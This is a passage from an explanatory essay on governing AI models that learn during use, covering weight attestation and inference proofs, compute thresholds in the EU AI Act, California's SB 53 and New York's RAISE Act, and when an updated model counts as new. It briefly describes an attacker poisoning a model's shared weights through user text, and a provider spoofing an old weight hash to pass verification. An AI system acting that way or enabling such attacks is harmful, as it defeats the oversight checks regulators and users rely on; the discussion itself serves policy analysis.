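Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a statement of what they loaded there, which is called attestation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running a safety benchmark inside such an environment and publishing the signed result, so that users can check that they are dealing with the model that passed. Users don't need the weights for this check, but they do need to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a throughput loss of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard settings.

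*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which the processor hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that measurement for every later answer. This works for a frozen model, but the example model's attestation would be out of date after the first update. Sharif's proposal has the same problem. It would attach a signed hash of the deployed weights to every response, and a full check would compare it with the hash recorded at deployment. If the weights had changed, the provider could repeat the old hash, which would be false, or send the new one, which would fail the check. An environment could instead attest to the starting weights and the update code, but that would certify the update rule and not the weights it produces.

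### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that works like a digest and binds the provider to specific weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider can supply a proof that those weights produced it. If the weights have changed, an honest provider can't produce a valid proof against the old commitment.

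Proofs are now possible for large models but still expensive. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and cost 6.4 cents. If the price grew in proportion to weights and tokens, proofs for all the example model's requests would cost about $3.4 million a day. The provider must also serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. That version's most likely next token matched the ordinary model's 86.3% of the time. *Maverick* (2026) reports that FlashProve, Anthropic's system for a model with 400 billion weights, takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

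Checking a random sample of requests takes much less computation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audited a small fraction of requests and reduced throughput by less than 1%. This works because the provider is supposed to serve everyone the same model, so systematic cheating eventually turns up in the sample. If every user has different weights, a clean result for one user is little evidence about another user's model.

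*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead checks random samples of the computation within each answer, which lets the provider keep its ordinary software. A published commitment identifies the model and covers its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule. At the default settings, the guarantee applies only if at least half of some category of the computation is wrong. The fast weights are about 11% of the example model, so the guarantee might not cover changes confined to them.

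Every legitimate update also needs a new commitment. In tests for *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving training, committing to a model took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, committing to the example model would take about two and a half hours. Committing to the fast weights alone would take 17 to 19 minutes, and the model changes them ten times per request. Other schemes may be faster, but the provider would still have to prove both that the update followed the rules and that the answer came from the updated weights.

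A weaker proof might be enough for some purposes. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) defines proofs that new weights differ from a committed base by no more than a set limit, such as the number of weights changed or the total size of the change. The original commitment then remains useful after an update. But the proofs limit changes to the weights, not behaviour, and Astra's repair would have satisfied a very strict limit on the number of weights changed.

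### Are fast weights "weights" in law?

In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, SB 53 defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is "adjusted through training" and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The definition doesn't require the parameter to be in a stored checkpoint, or the training to take place before release.

On a plain reading, fast weights qualify because training adjusts them before release and during use. Weights that a model edits directly, without training, probably qualify too, because training originally set them.

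It is difficult to decide which changing values count as weights. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) treats a layer's recurrent state, its running summary of the text so far, as the parameter that test-time training adapts. If that state is a model weight, so is the running total in any model with linear attention, and the law covers numbers that most engineers would call the model's memory of a conversation. A court could limit the term to parameters that already had a trained value at release. This would exclude a running total that starts at zero, but it would also exclude an adapter that the provider adds and trains later, which is hard to reconcile with the words "adjusted through training".

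Whether fast weights count as weights affects when a harmful change is an unauthorised modification of weights, and so a critical safety incident under SB 53. Suppose an attacker feeds a model text that shifts its shared weights, and the changed model later gives advice that injures someone. If fast weights count, the attacker has modified the model's weights, and the dispute is over whether the change was authorised. The developer approved the update rule and chose to learn from users' text, but never approved this result. If fast weights don't count, the attacker has modified no weights and has only sent a misleading prompt. The question would not yet arise for the example model, because its original training compute was only about a sixteenth of the threshold for a frontier model.

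## Counting compute spent after release

Whether the example model stays below that threshold depends on what counts as training. Its provider used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP before release, and the model has kept learning from users since then. If a rule adds the compute used for this later learning to the original total, the model could move into a stricter legal category just by staying in use.

### The thresholds

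EU law has two compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The figure is only a guide, so a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 falls inside it. A July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), still gives the figure as 10^23.

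Article 51 of the AI Act sets the second threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

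California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of a frontier model, including the threshold and the wording on later modifications. An earlier version of the RAISE Act also had cost tests, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total.

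The example model therefore starts out as a general-purpose model in the EU, at 63% of the systemic-risk threshold.

### How the Commission counts

For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, the European Commission gives the formula

C ≈ 6PD

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is made up of two operations per weight to process a token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the weights should change. This is the rule of thumb behind the example model's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

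A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed, and U is the average share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model for 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

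The two EU thresholds use slightly different totals. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts "cumulative" compute, which generally means all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
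| Generating training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model | Yes |
| Generating training data that is public | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs then teach this one | No |
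| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The row on private training data is hard to apply to models that learn in use. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The rule clearly covers a model that writes its own training examples, because it generates them in order to learn. But Cursor's Composer learned from work it had done for paying customers, and a literal reading of the rule would count the compute used for that ordinary work as training compute.

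Counting the compute used to generate training data could make the total much larger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the Commission's research centre, discusses AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so the total is about 540 times larger if the games count. Erben and colleagues would count them, because the program produced them for its own training and they would be much less useful to any other model. The case for counting a customer's coding session is weaker, because the session has value apart from training.

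The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider honestly judges it to be within 30% of the reported figure, and it expects the provider to document its assumptions. If the provider of the example model reports 6.3 × 10^24, the true figure could be between 4.4 and 8.2 × 10^24. That whole range is below the threshold, but the margin matters much more as the total rises towards it.

### "Prior to deployment"

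The EU texts conflict over compute spent after release. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that cumulative compute includes compute used for activities meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, creating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission quotes this passage in its guidelines, then tells providers to include any compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", with no cut-off date. It also asks a provider whose first estimate is below 10^25 to keep monitoring compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle", which includes the time the model is on the market and in use.

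On one reading, the count stops at release. The recital is the Act's own explanation of the term, and the words "prior to deployment" would have no effect if later compute counted too. The guidelines can't override the recital, since they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the next recital, providers can know in advance whether they will cross the threshold because they allocate computing resources beforehand. That also fits a training run with a planned end, whereas providers can't plan their users' requests in the same way.

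The other reading is that the count continues. Recitals help a court to interpret a law but are not themselves binding. Article 51, which is, refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's training and sets no end date. The recital also uses the word "includes", so its list may be incomplete. Stopping at release would make the threshold easy to avoid, since a provider could release a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and carry on training it the next day. And the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main pre-training run, before or after release, as development of the same model. (If another company does the modifying, it becomes a provider itself only when it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.)

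A court might reconcile the two by asking what the provider deployed, and when. Cursor trained each version of Composer before giving it to users, so that training came "prior to deployment" of that version. The same argument would cover the example model's shared updates, which the provider merges into a new set of weights before anyone uses them. It would not cover an update made during a request and discarded afterwards. This reading seems the most sensible, because it prevents easy evasion without treating each answer as a training run. But it assumes that the same model can be deployed many times, and the Act's related term, "placing on the market", covers only the first time.

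If shared updates do count, the duty to notify arises early, because a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, even if it won't do so for some time. The provider of the example model could estimate the date from its traffic figures soon after release. If it had planned the daily updates and could forecast demand, it might have known before pre-training began that the model would cross the threshold.

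### Modifications "the developer applies"

SB 53 sets no cut-off at deployment for counting compute. In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, the total includes the original training run, any subsequent fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It is unclear whether the developer "applies" an update that a user's input triggers.

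When the model runs on the developer's own servers, there is a good case that the developer "applies" the compute used to update it. The developer wrote the update rule, runs it and decides whether to keep the result. The user supplies some text and may not know that the model learns from it. On this view, the user is a source of training data, like the author of a web page that ends up in the pre-training set. The case against is that "applies" suggests a decision to make a particular change, whereas the developer has only set up a process that makes changes without further decisions.

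The argument is much weaker for a model that people download. If a hospital runs a copy on its own computers and the copy learns from the hospital's records, the developer may not know that it has been updated. It's also uncertain whether the words "the developer applies" limit the whole list or only its last item. If they limit only the last item, fine-tuning by anybody could count towards the total. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the total as covering initial training and subsequent fine-tuning or modifications, and doesn't mention who carries them out.

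The clause also requires a modification to be "material". A single update of the example model is not, but three months of shared updates increase its training compute by more than half. The clause refers to a "preceding" model, which implies that the modification produces a successor. Shared updates produce a successor every day, retained updates produce one for each user, and discarded updates produce none.

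SB 53 also covers developers who have started training a model and intend to use enough compute to cross the threshold. A developer that plans years of daily updates might therefore be a frontier developer from the start, before its total compute reaches 10^26 operations.

### Adding up the example model's updates

Each request to the example model involves 10,000 tokens, so by the Commission's formula an update takes at most 6 × 70 billion × 10,000 = 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP. With ten million requests a day, the daily total is at most 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. By the hardware formula, about 980 of the chips in the Commission's example could do that work if they ran all day at 50% utilisation.

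The provider needs another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 10^25, which takes 88 days. Reaching 10^26 takes about six years, by which time most providers would have replaced the model. A bigger model that starts closer to 10^26, with 700 billion weights and 9 × 10^25 FLOP of original training, would pass it in 24 days with the same traffic.

These figures add up the updates from every request. That is clearly right for shared updates, because all the learning ends up in one set of weights. For the other two variants, a regulator could count either the compute spent on all running copies or only the compute spent on the updates that led from the released checkpoint to one particular copy's weights.

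| Variant | Summed over all copies | Along one line of descent |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded updates | Passes 10^25 after 88 days | Never more than 4.2 × 10^15 above the original total |
| Retained updates | Passes 10^25 after 88 days | Rises by about 0.002% a year for a user who sends 100 requests a day |
| Shared updates | Passes 10^25 after 88 days | Passes 10^25 after 88 days |

A retained copy used 100 times a day would take about 24,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The legal category of the first two variants therefore depends on which compute is added together, and none of the texts specifies this explicitly.

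Some of the Commission's wording favours summing compute over all copies. The Commission defines a model broadly, so the provider's later development counts as part of the same model, and it includes compute that contributes to parameter updates "in the model". If 500,000 personal copies are all the same model, the compute for all their updates counts towards it. But this gives an odd result when updates are discarded. On day 89 the provider would have a model with systemic risk only because more people had used it, even though every request still started from the checkpoint released on day one.

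The rest of the Commission's rules fit the line of descent better. The general rule covers compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and a discarded update contributes to only one answer. The compute behind merged weights counts because the merged model contains them. The Commission does count the compute used to generate discarded samples of training data, because the developer had to generate all the samples to find the ones worth keeping. That reason doesn't apply to discarded updates, since later updates don't depend on them.

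Counting by line of descent has a loophole, though the rule on merging closes most of it. A provider could keep half a million personal copies for a year, adding almost no compute to any one of them, and then average their weights into one model. The year's updates across all the copies come to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the merged model's total would jump to about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold. The regulator would have to make sure that the provider counted the original training run only once, because counting it for each copy would give a meaningless total of over 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

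The 88-day figure also depends on what counts as part of an update. The figure of 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP assumes that the model adjusts all its weights, but in the end-to-end design of Tandon and colleagues, only some of the weights in the last quarter of the blocks change. Reading the text takes 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, which the model would need to spend anyway to answer the request. Computing the changes to 8 billion fast weights takes only about 5 × 10^14 more. Shared updates would therefore reach 10^25 FLOP after about six and a half months if the reading counts, or about two years if only the extra work does. The reading contributes directly to the update, because the model's error can't be computed without it, so it probably belongs in the total under the Commission's wording.

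Even if the provider and the regulator agree on everything else, the 30% margin means that a model estimated to pass 10^25 on day 88 could actually have passed it as early as day 33 or as late as day 190. The hardware formula can't narrow this range much, because the same chips answer users and train the model. Erben and colleagues found that estimates from hardware and from parameters differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they propose that providers report both and use the geometric mean. For a model that trains while it serves users, much of the gap between the two estimates would depend on how busy the service was.

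### Leaving out small updates

Regulators could ignore learning below a certain size. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The suggestion was for a US executive order that is no longer in force, but the reasoning applies generally. According to a published scaling law, which relates a model's error to the compute that went into it, 14.4% more compute lowers the error by 2%, about the smallest improvement researchers could reliably distinguish from chance. Erben and colleagues would let providers leave out of their detailed records any operations that together take less than 20% of the total.

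The words "in the aggregate" are essential for a model that learns continually, because each update is tiny. Together, the example model's shared updates would pass the 15% mark after 23 days and the 20% mark after 38. A retained copy would take thousands of years to reach these marks.

Both proposals are based on the assumption that a small amount of compute makes only a small difference. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, including a method that greatly improved a language model's performance on various tasks with 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute. GPT-6 Astra repaired a small model, as described earlier, without training it. Exempting small updates can reduce paperwork, but it doesn't ensure that they are harmless.

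### Is compute still a good proxy?

Erben and colleagues defend training compute as a stand-in for capability because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before release, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with cost, so the rules fall on companies with money. They consider it the best proxy available, but only for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) similarly treats a threshold as a means to an end, and one that needs a procedure for updating it.

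Most of these advantages shrink when a model learns in use. The provider can't know the total compute before release, because it depends on how many people use the model. Of two models identical at release, the more popular one would reach a compute threshold first. Outsiders also can't easily separate the compute used for training from the compute used to answer requests. Total compute is a weaker guide to capability too, because scaling laws describe training on large and varied collections of text, whereas users' requests repeat one another and may teach the model little new. After 88 days of shared updates, the example model has used as much compute as one trained with 10^25 FLOP from the start, but it may not be as capable.

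Critics had already attacked the proxy for other reasons. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a single number departs from the AI Act's original technology-neutral approach. A larger group objects that models can now do better on hard problems by reasoning for longer or trying many answers, which takes inference compute that no threshold counts. The philosopher Toby Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much compute on each task. By the same rule, the example model would need only about twice its usual inference compute to match a model at the EU threshold, with no change to its weights. Ord notes that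 many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, so the rule doesn't hold indefinitely.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that companies use about four times as much compute for inference as for training, and predicts that the ratio will rise. It adds that training a model to make use of extra inference can take very little compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count inference compute towards the threshold. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Ord sees a serious problem with this, because current thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, and a threshold that included inference would depend on how somebody uses the model. The same model could be above the threshold for a customer who pays for long reasoning and below it for everyone else.

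Ord's distinction also helps in choosing between the two sums. Discarded updates belong with inference because they improve one answer and leave the model unchanged, so adding them up over all copies would measure use. Shared updates change the model that everyone receives, so counting them fits the purpose of a training threshold. Retained updates are in between, since they change a copy that only one user has.

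*Beyond Training* concludes from this debate that a compute threshold is useful as a first screen but can't govern what happens once a model is in use. EU law already treats the threshold partly as a first screen. A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can try to show, for example with benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It could therefore act on a model that had become dangerous through learning in use without deciding which FLOP to count. The threshold itself may change. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year.

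## When a changed model counts as a new model

Under EU rules, the provider of the example model could change its weights every day for years and still have the same model. The European Commission counts a general-purpose model's lifecycle from the start of its "large pre-training run", the foundational training on a large amount of data that gives the model its general capabilities. Anything the provider then does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of that lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad approach because providers keep merging, compressing and retraining their models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

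Under the rule, a changed model is still the same model if it descends from the same training run and the same company is responsible for it, no matter how many weights have changed or how differently it behaves. After 150 days, the example model's shared updates would have used as much compute as its original training, but in law it would still be the model its provider released in January. The guidelines set no limit on such updates, so a provider could try to present its next flagship model as an update to the last one. That claim would be plausible only if training continued from the old weights, since a run that starts from random weights is clearly a new foundational run.

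### What the rule settles and what it costs

A provider places a model on the EU market only once, so the duties that apply at that point don't apply again with each update. For example, a provider that has notified the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify it again the next day just because the weights have changed.

An exception applies to a provider that has persuaded the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced, despite its training compute. It must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. Suppose the provider of the example model persuaded the Commission on day 88 by pointing to modest benchmark scores. If the scores then rose a lot because the model kept learning, the provider would have to notify the Commission again.

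The rule also affects deadlines. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's FAQ. A model released in June 2025 and updated daily since then counts as the same model. Its provider would therefore apparently get the extra time, even though nobody has used the June 2025 weights for over a year.

In return, the provider must keep its technical documentation current throughout the model's lifecycle, including the account of how it trained the model and the results of its evaluations. It must also keep current the information it gives to companies that build on the model.

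The provider's copyright policy has to cover later training data too. For shared updates, that data is the 100 billion tokens a day that pass through users' requests, and some users will paste in articles whose publishers have opted out of AI training. Text copied from a publisher's website doesn't include the site's opt-out notice, so the provider would have trouble respecting it. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content. The Commission left the question of when to update that summary to a separate template.

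If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also continuously assess and reduce that risk. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, and doesn't expect a full assessment after every change.

### When a safety report needs updating

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about timing. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.6, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the signatory to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. One such ground is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities,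 for example through further training. Others include a serious incident, a change in how people use the model, and new findings that cast doubt on the original tests.

If the signatory made the change deliberately, it has to complete a full risk assessment and update the report before it releases the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do both after it becomes aware of the problem.

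Changes from learning in use could count as deliberate or not. Shared updates look deliberate, because the provider merges the changes and sends out the result, as Cursor did with Composer. Retained updates are less clear, because the provider deliberately switched on the learning but never chose what any particular copy would learn. If these changes don't count as deliberate, the more lenient deadline applies to the changes the provider knows least about. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could avoid this by treating the decision to switch on learning as the deliberate change. The provider would then have to assess in advance what its update rule might produce.

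It is also hard to say when a gradual change becomes material. At 10^25 FLOP, one day of shared updates adds about 0.4% to the example model's training compute, which would rarely matter alone, but a few months' worth might. The Code doesn't specify which earlier version to compare with. However, signatories must send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless, among other exceptions, the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) haven't changed since the last report. This suggests using the last report as the baseline, so small changes add up. Over six months, the example model's training compute would grow by about 77%, and its provider could hardly assume that nothing had changed.

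Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in advance. The European Commission lets them define these points by measures such as time, training compute or inference compute. This part of the Code suits continual learning best. The provider of the example model could run the tests after every further 10^24 FLOP of learning, about once every 24 days, and do a fuller assessment if the results looked worrying.

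CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code's risk process goes far beyond current industry practice. CSET lists significantly updating an existing model as an example of a decision that requires the full process. A signatory must also outline in its report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. A provider whose model learns in use could describe the update rule there, so the AI Office would at least know that the weights were going to change.

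Incident reports are a weak point of the lifecycle rule. Signatories must report which model was involved in a serious incident and analyse the root cause. But the rule treats the example model as the same model in January and June, so the AI Office couldn't tell from its name alone which weights gave the harmful answer. The Code's preamble says relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, so companies need to keep records beforehand. For a model that overwrites its own weights, those records would have to include enough information to reconstruct the earlier weights.

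### When a customer becomes the provider

A different rule applies when another company, called a downstream modifier, changes the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's guidelines call this figure "indicative", so a modification that used less compute but had a large effect could still count. The Commission's FAQ presents the figure more like a fixed rule.

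For an ordinary dense model, a third of the compute means about a third as much data. To reach the threshold, a company modifying the example model would have to train it on about 5 trillion tokens. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a bigger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat large and small models unequally. It also argues that the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the original provider should allow for smaller modifications in its own assessment.

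Suppose a customer downloads the example model, runs it on its own machines with the usual 10 million requests a day, and merges the updates daily. The customer counts as a provider once the updates have used a third of the original compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes 50 days. If the model changes only its fast weights, as in the end-to-end design described earlier, it takes about 110 days. A hospital with 10,000 requests a day would take 137 years to reach the same threshold.

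The Commission has fallback values for a modifier that can't be expected to know the original training compute and can't estimate it.

| What the customer knows | Threshold in FLOP | Time to reach it at 10 million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute was 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 50 days |
| Compute unknown, model has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^23) | 19 hours |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 (a third of 10^25) | 79 days |

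For the example model, the threshold is 63 times lower if the customer doesn't know the original training compute. If the original provider keeps that figure secret, a busy customer could become a provider within a day, unless it can work out the figure from the number of weights and training tokens.

The 50-day figure assumes that all the updates count as one modification. Each daily merge uses 0.67% of the original compute, so if every merge were a separate modification, the customer would never reach the one-third threshold. The guidelines refer to "the modification" and don't address a series of them. Adding the updates together seems right, because the Commission treats the provider's own series of changes as a single development, and because otherwise anyone could avoid the threshold by training in instalments. If the customer kept separate updates for each user, the total would again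 depend on whether to count the updates to all copies or only those in one copy's history. No single copy would come close to a third.

A customer that becomes a provider has fairly light duties. It must document what it changed and which data it used, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only that data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the customer must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

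The example model has no systemic risk on day 50, but its total compute passes 10^25 FLOP on day 88. The guidelines' passage on modifiers doesn't cover a customer that takes a model past that threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the compute used to train the model, regardless of who used it, so the customer would probably have to notify the Commission at that point. The customer could stay below both thresholds by going back to the released checkpoint every seven weeks, but this would erase everything the model had learned since its release.

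The original provider and a customer could apply the same updates to the same checkpoint and end up with identical weights. After 51 days, the provider's model would still count as the old one, while the customer would count as the provider of a modified model. This is a reasonable way to decide who does the paperwork, but it doesn't help a user determine whether the January tests still apply.

### Who made the change?

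The one-third rule applies only if somebody other than the provider made the change. The Commission explains in a footnote that this must be assessed case by case and that control over the model's weights may be an important factor.

When a user's text causes an update on the provider's servers, the change counts as the provider's because the provider controls the weights. The same is probably true under SB 53, which uses the phrase "the developer applies". The amount of compute also supports attributing the change to the provider, since a user who sends 20 requests a day would need about 68,000 years to use a third of the original training compute.

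It is less clear who makes the change when a business fine-tunes a model through the provider's online interface, which is the footnote's example. The business chooses the data, starts each training run and decides which version to use, but it may never be able to download the weights. The provider is the modifier if control means possessing the weights, but the business has the stronger claim if control means deciding what they will become.

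When a hospital runs a downloaded copy, it counts as the modifier because it possesses the weights, even though the provider wrote the update rule and the hospital's staff may not know that the model is learning. If the copy also sent its weight changes back for the provider to merge into the main model, the hospital would arguably be training on the provider's behalf, and that training would again be part of the original model's lifecycle.

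A hospital that keeps its changes to itself will almost certainly stay below the one-third threshold, so it doesn't become a provider. The original provider didn't make the changes, so neither has a clear duty under these rules to document them. The Commission accepts this for ordinary fine-tuning because it wants companies to build on existing models without heavy paperwork. But with ordinary fine-tuning, someone at least decided to change the model and presumably checked the result, whereas perhaps nobody does either when the hospital's copy updates itself every day.

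### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

Unlike the EU's lifecycle rule, California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report by the time it deploys a "substantially modified" version of its own frontier model.

The law, as AGORA reproduces it, defines "deploy" and "model weight" but not "substantially modified". Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework that describes how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new transparency report. They must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to it. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports too, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to define the phrase.

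If developers define what counts as a new model, a company whose model learns in use could set a suitable threshold, such as a new report after a 10% rise in training compute or a five-point rise on a test of dangerous capabilities. But a developer also has a reason to set the threshold too high, because it can break the law by failing to follow its own framework. The main restraint is that anyone can read the threshold and object to it.

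An earlier California bill was much more precise. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it defined a "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities "by any means", including fine-tuning, giving it access to new tools or data, and removing safeguards. Under that definition, even an update that was later discarded would probably have counted if it made the model better at the task it was doing.

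So far, disputes about SB 53 have involved ordinary releases. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group could point to a named model and a release date. If a model improved at hacking through daily updates, outsiders might not know when to ask for a report.

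California's law on training data, AB 2013, does define its own term, "substantial modification", as an update to a system that "materially changes its functionality or performance", including the results of retraining or fine-tuning. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to publish documentation about their training data before making a new or substantially modified system available to Californians. AB 2013 has no compute threshold, so it would cover the example model, which is too small for SB 53. Developers must also disclose whether they are still collecting the data, which suits a model that learns from its users. But the law doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as material, or whether to compare an update with yesterday's version or the last documented one.

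New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026. The original act didn't require a transparency report, but Cooley notes that the amended one does and that the requirement mirrors California's. The bill text from the New York State Senate uses the same trigger as California's law, leaves the same phrase undefined, and requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they apply it. A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

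New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or whenever the information in it materially changes. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could change a model substantially without having to renew the statement early.

Customers are mostly outside both state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. A customer whose hosted copy keeps learning does more than host it, but both laws define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use" for training. On the most natural reading, the customer would have to use 10^26 operations of its own to become a frontier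 developer. With the example model's traffic, that would take six and a half years, compared with 50 days to become a provider under the EU's one-third rule.

The original developer may still have to report incidents involving a model that someone else has changed. New York's governor said, in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that an incident report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. This would help a developer whose model had been learning on a hospital's computers for a year, but the report might contain very little.

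Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Much of the federal debate has been about whether to override state rules. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* describes the RAISE Act as a counterweight to the Trump administration's efforts to override those rules.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it can't change them itself. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but lawmakers replaced that power with an annual report to the legislature, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

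The law never defined "substantially modified," so the term is not on the list for review. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both are harder when a model keeps learning in use, so the review could still take up the subject through the definition of a frontier model.

### When developers test a model again

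Both state laws leave the trigger to large developers, so the companies' own frameworks matter more than usual. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it follows under the EU Code. OpenAI runs a set of evaluations before it deploys a model. It also writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after deployment, and the word "may" leaves the company free to decide when.

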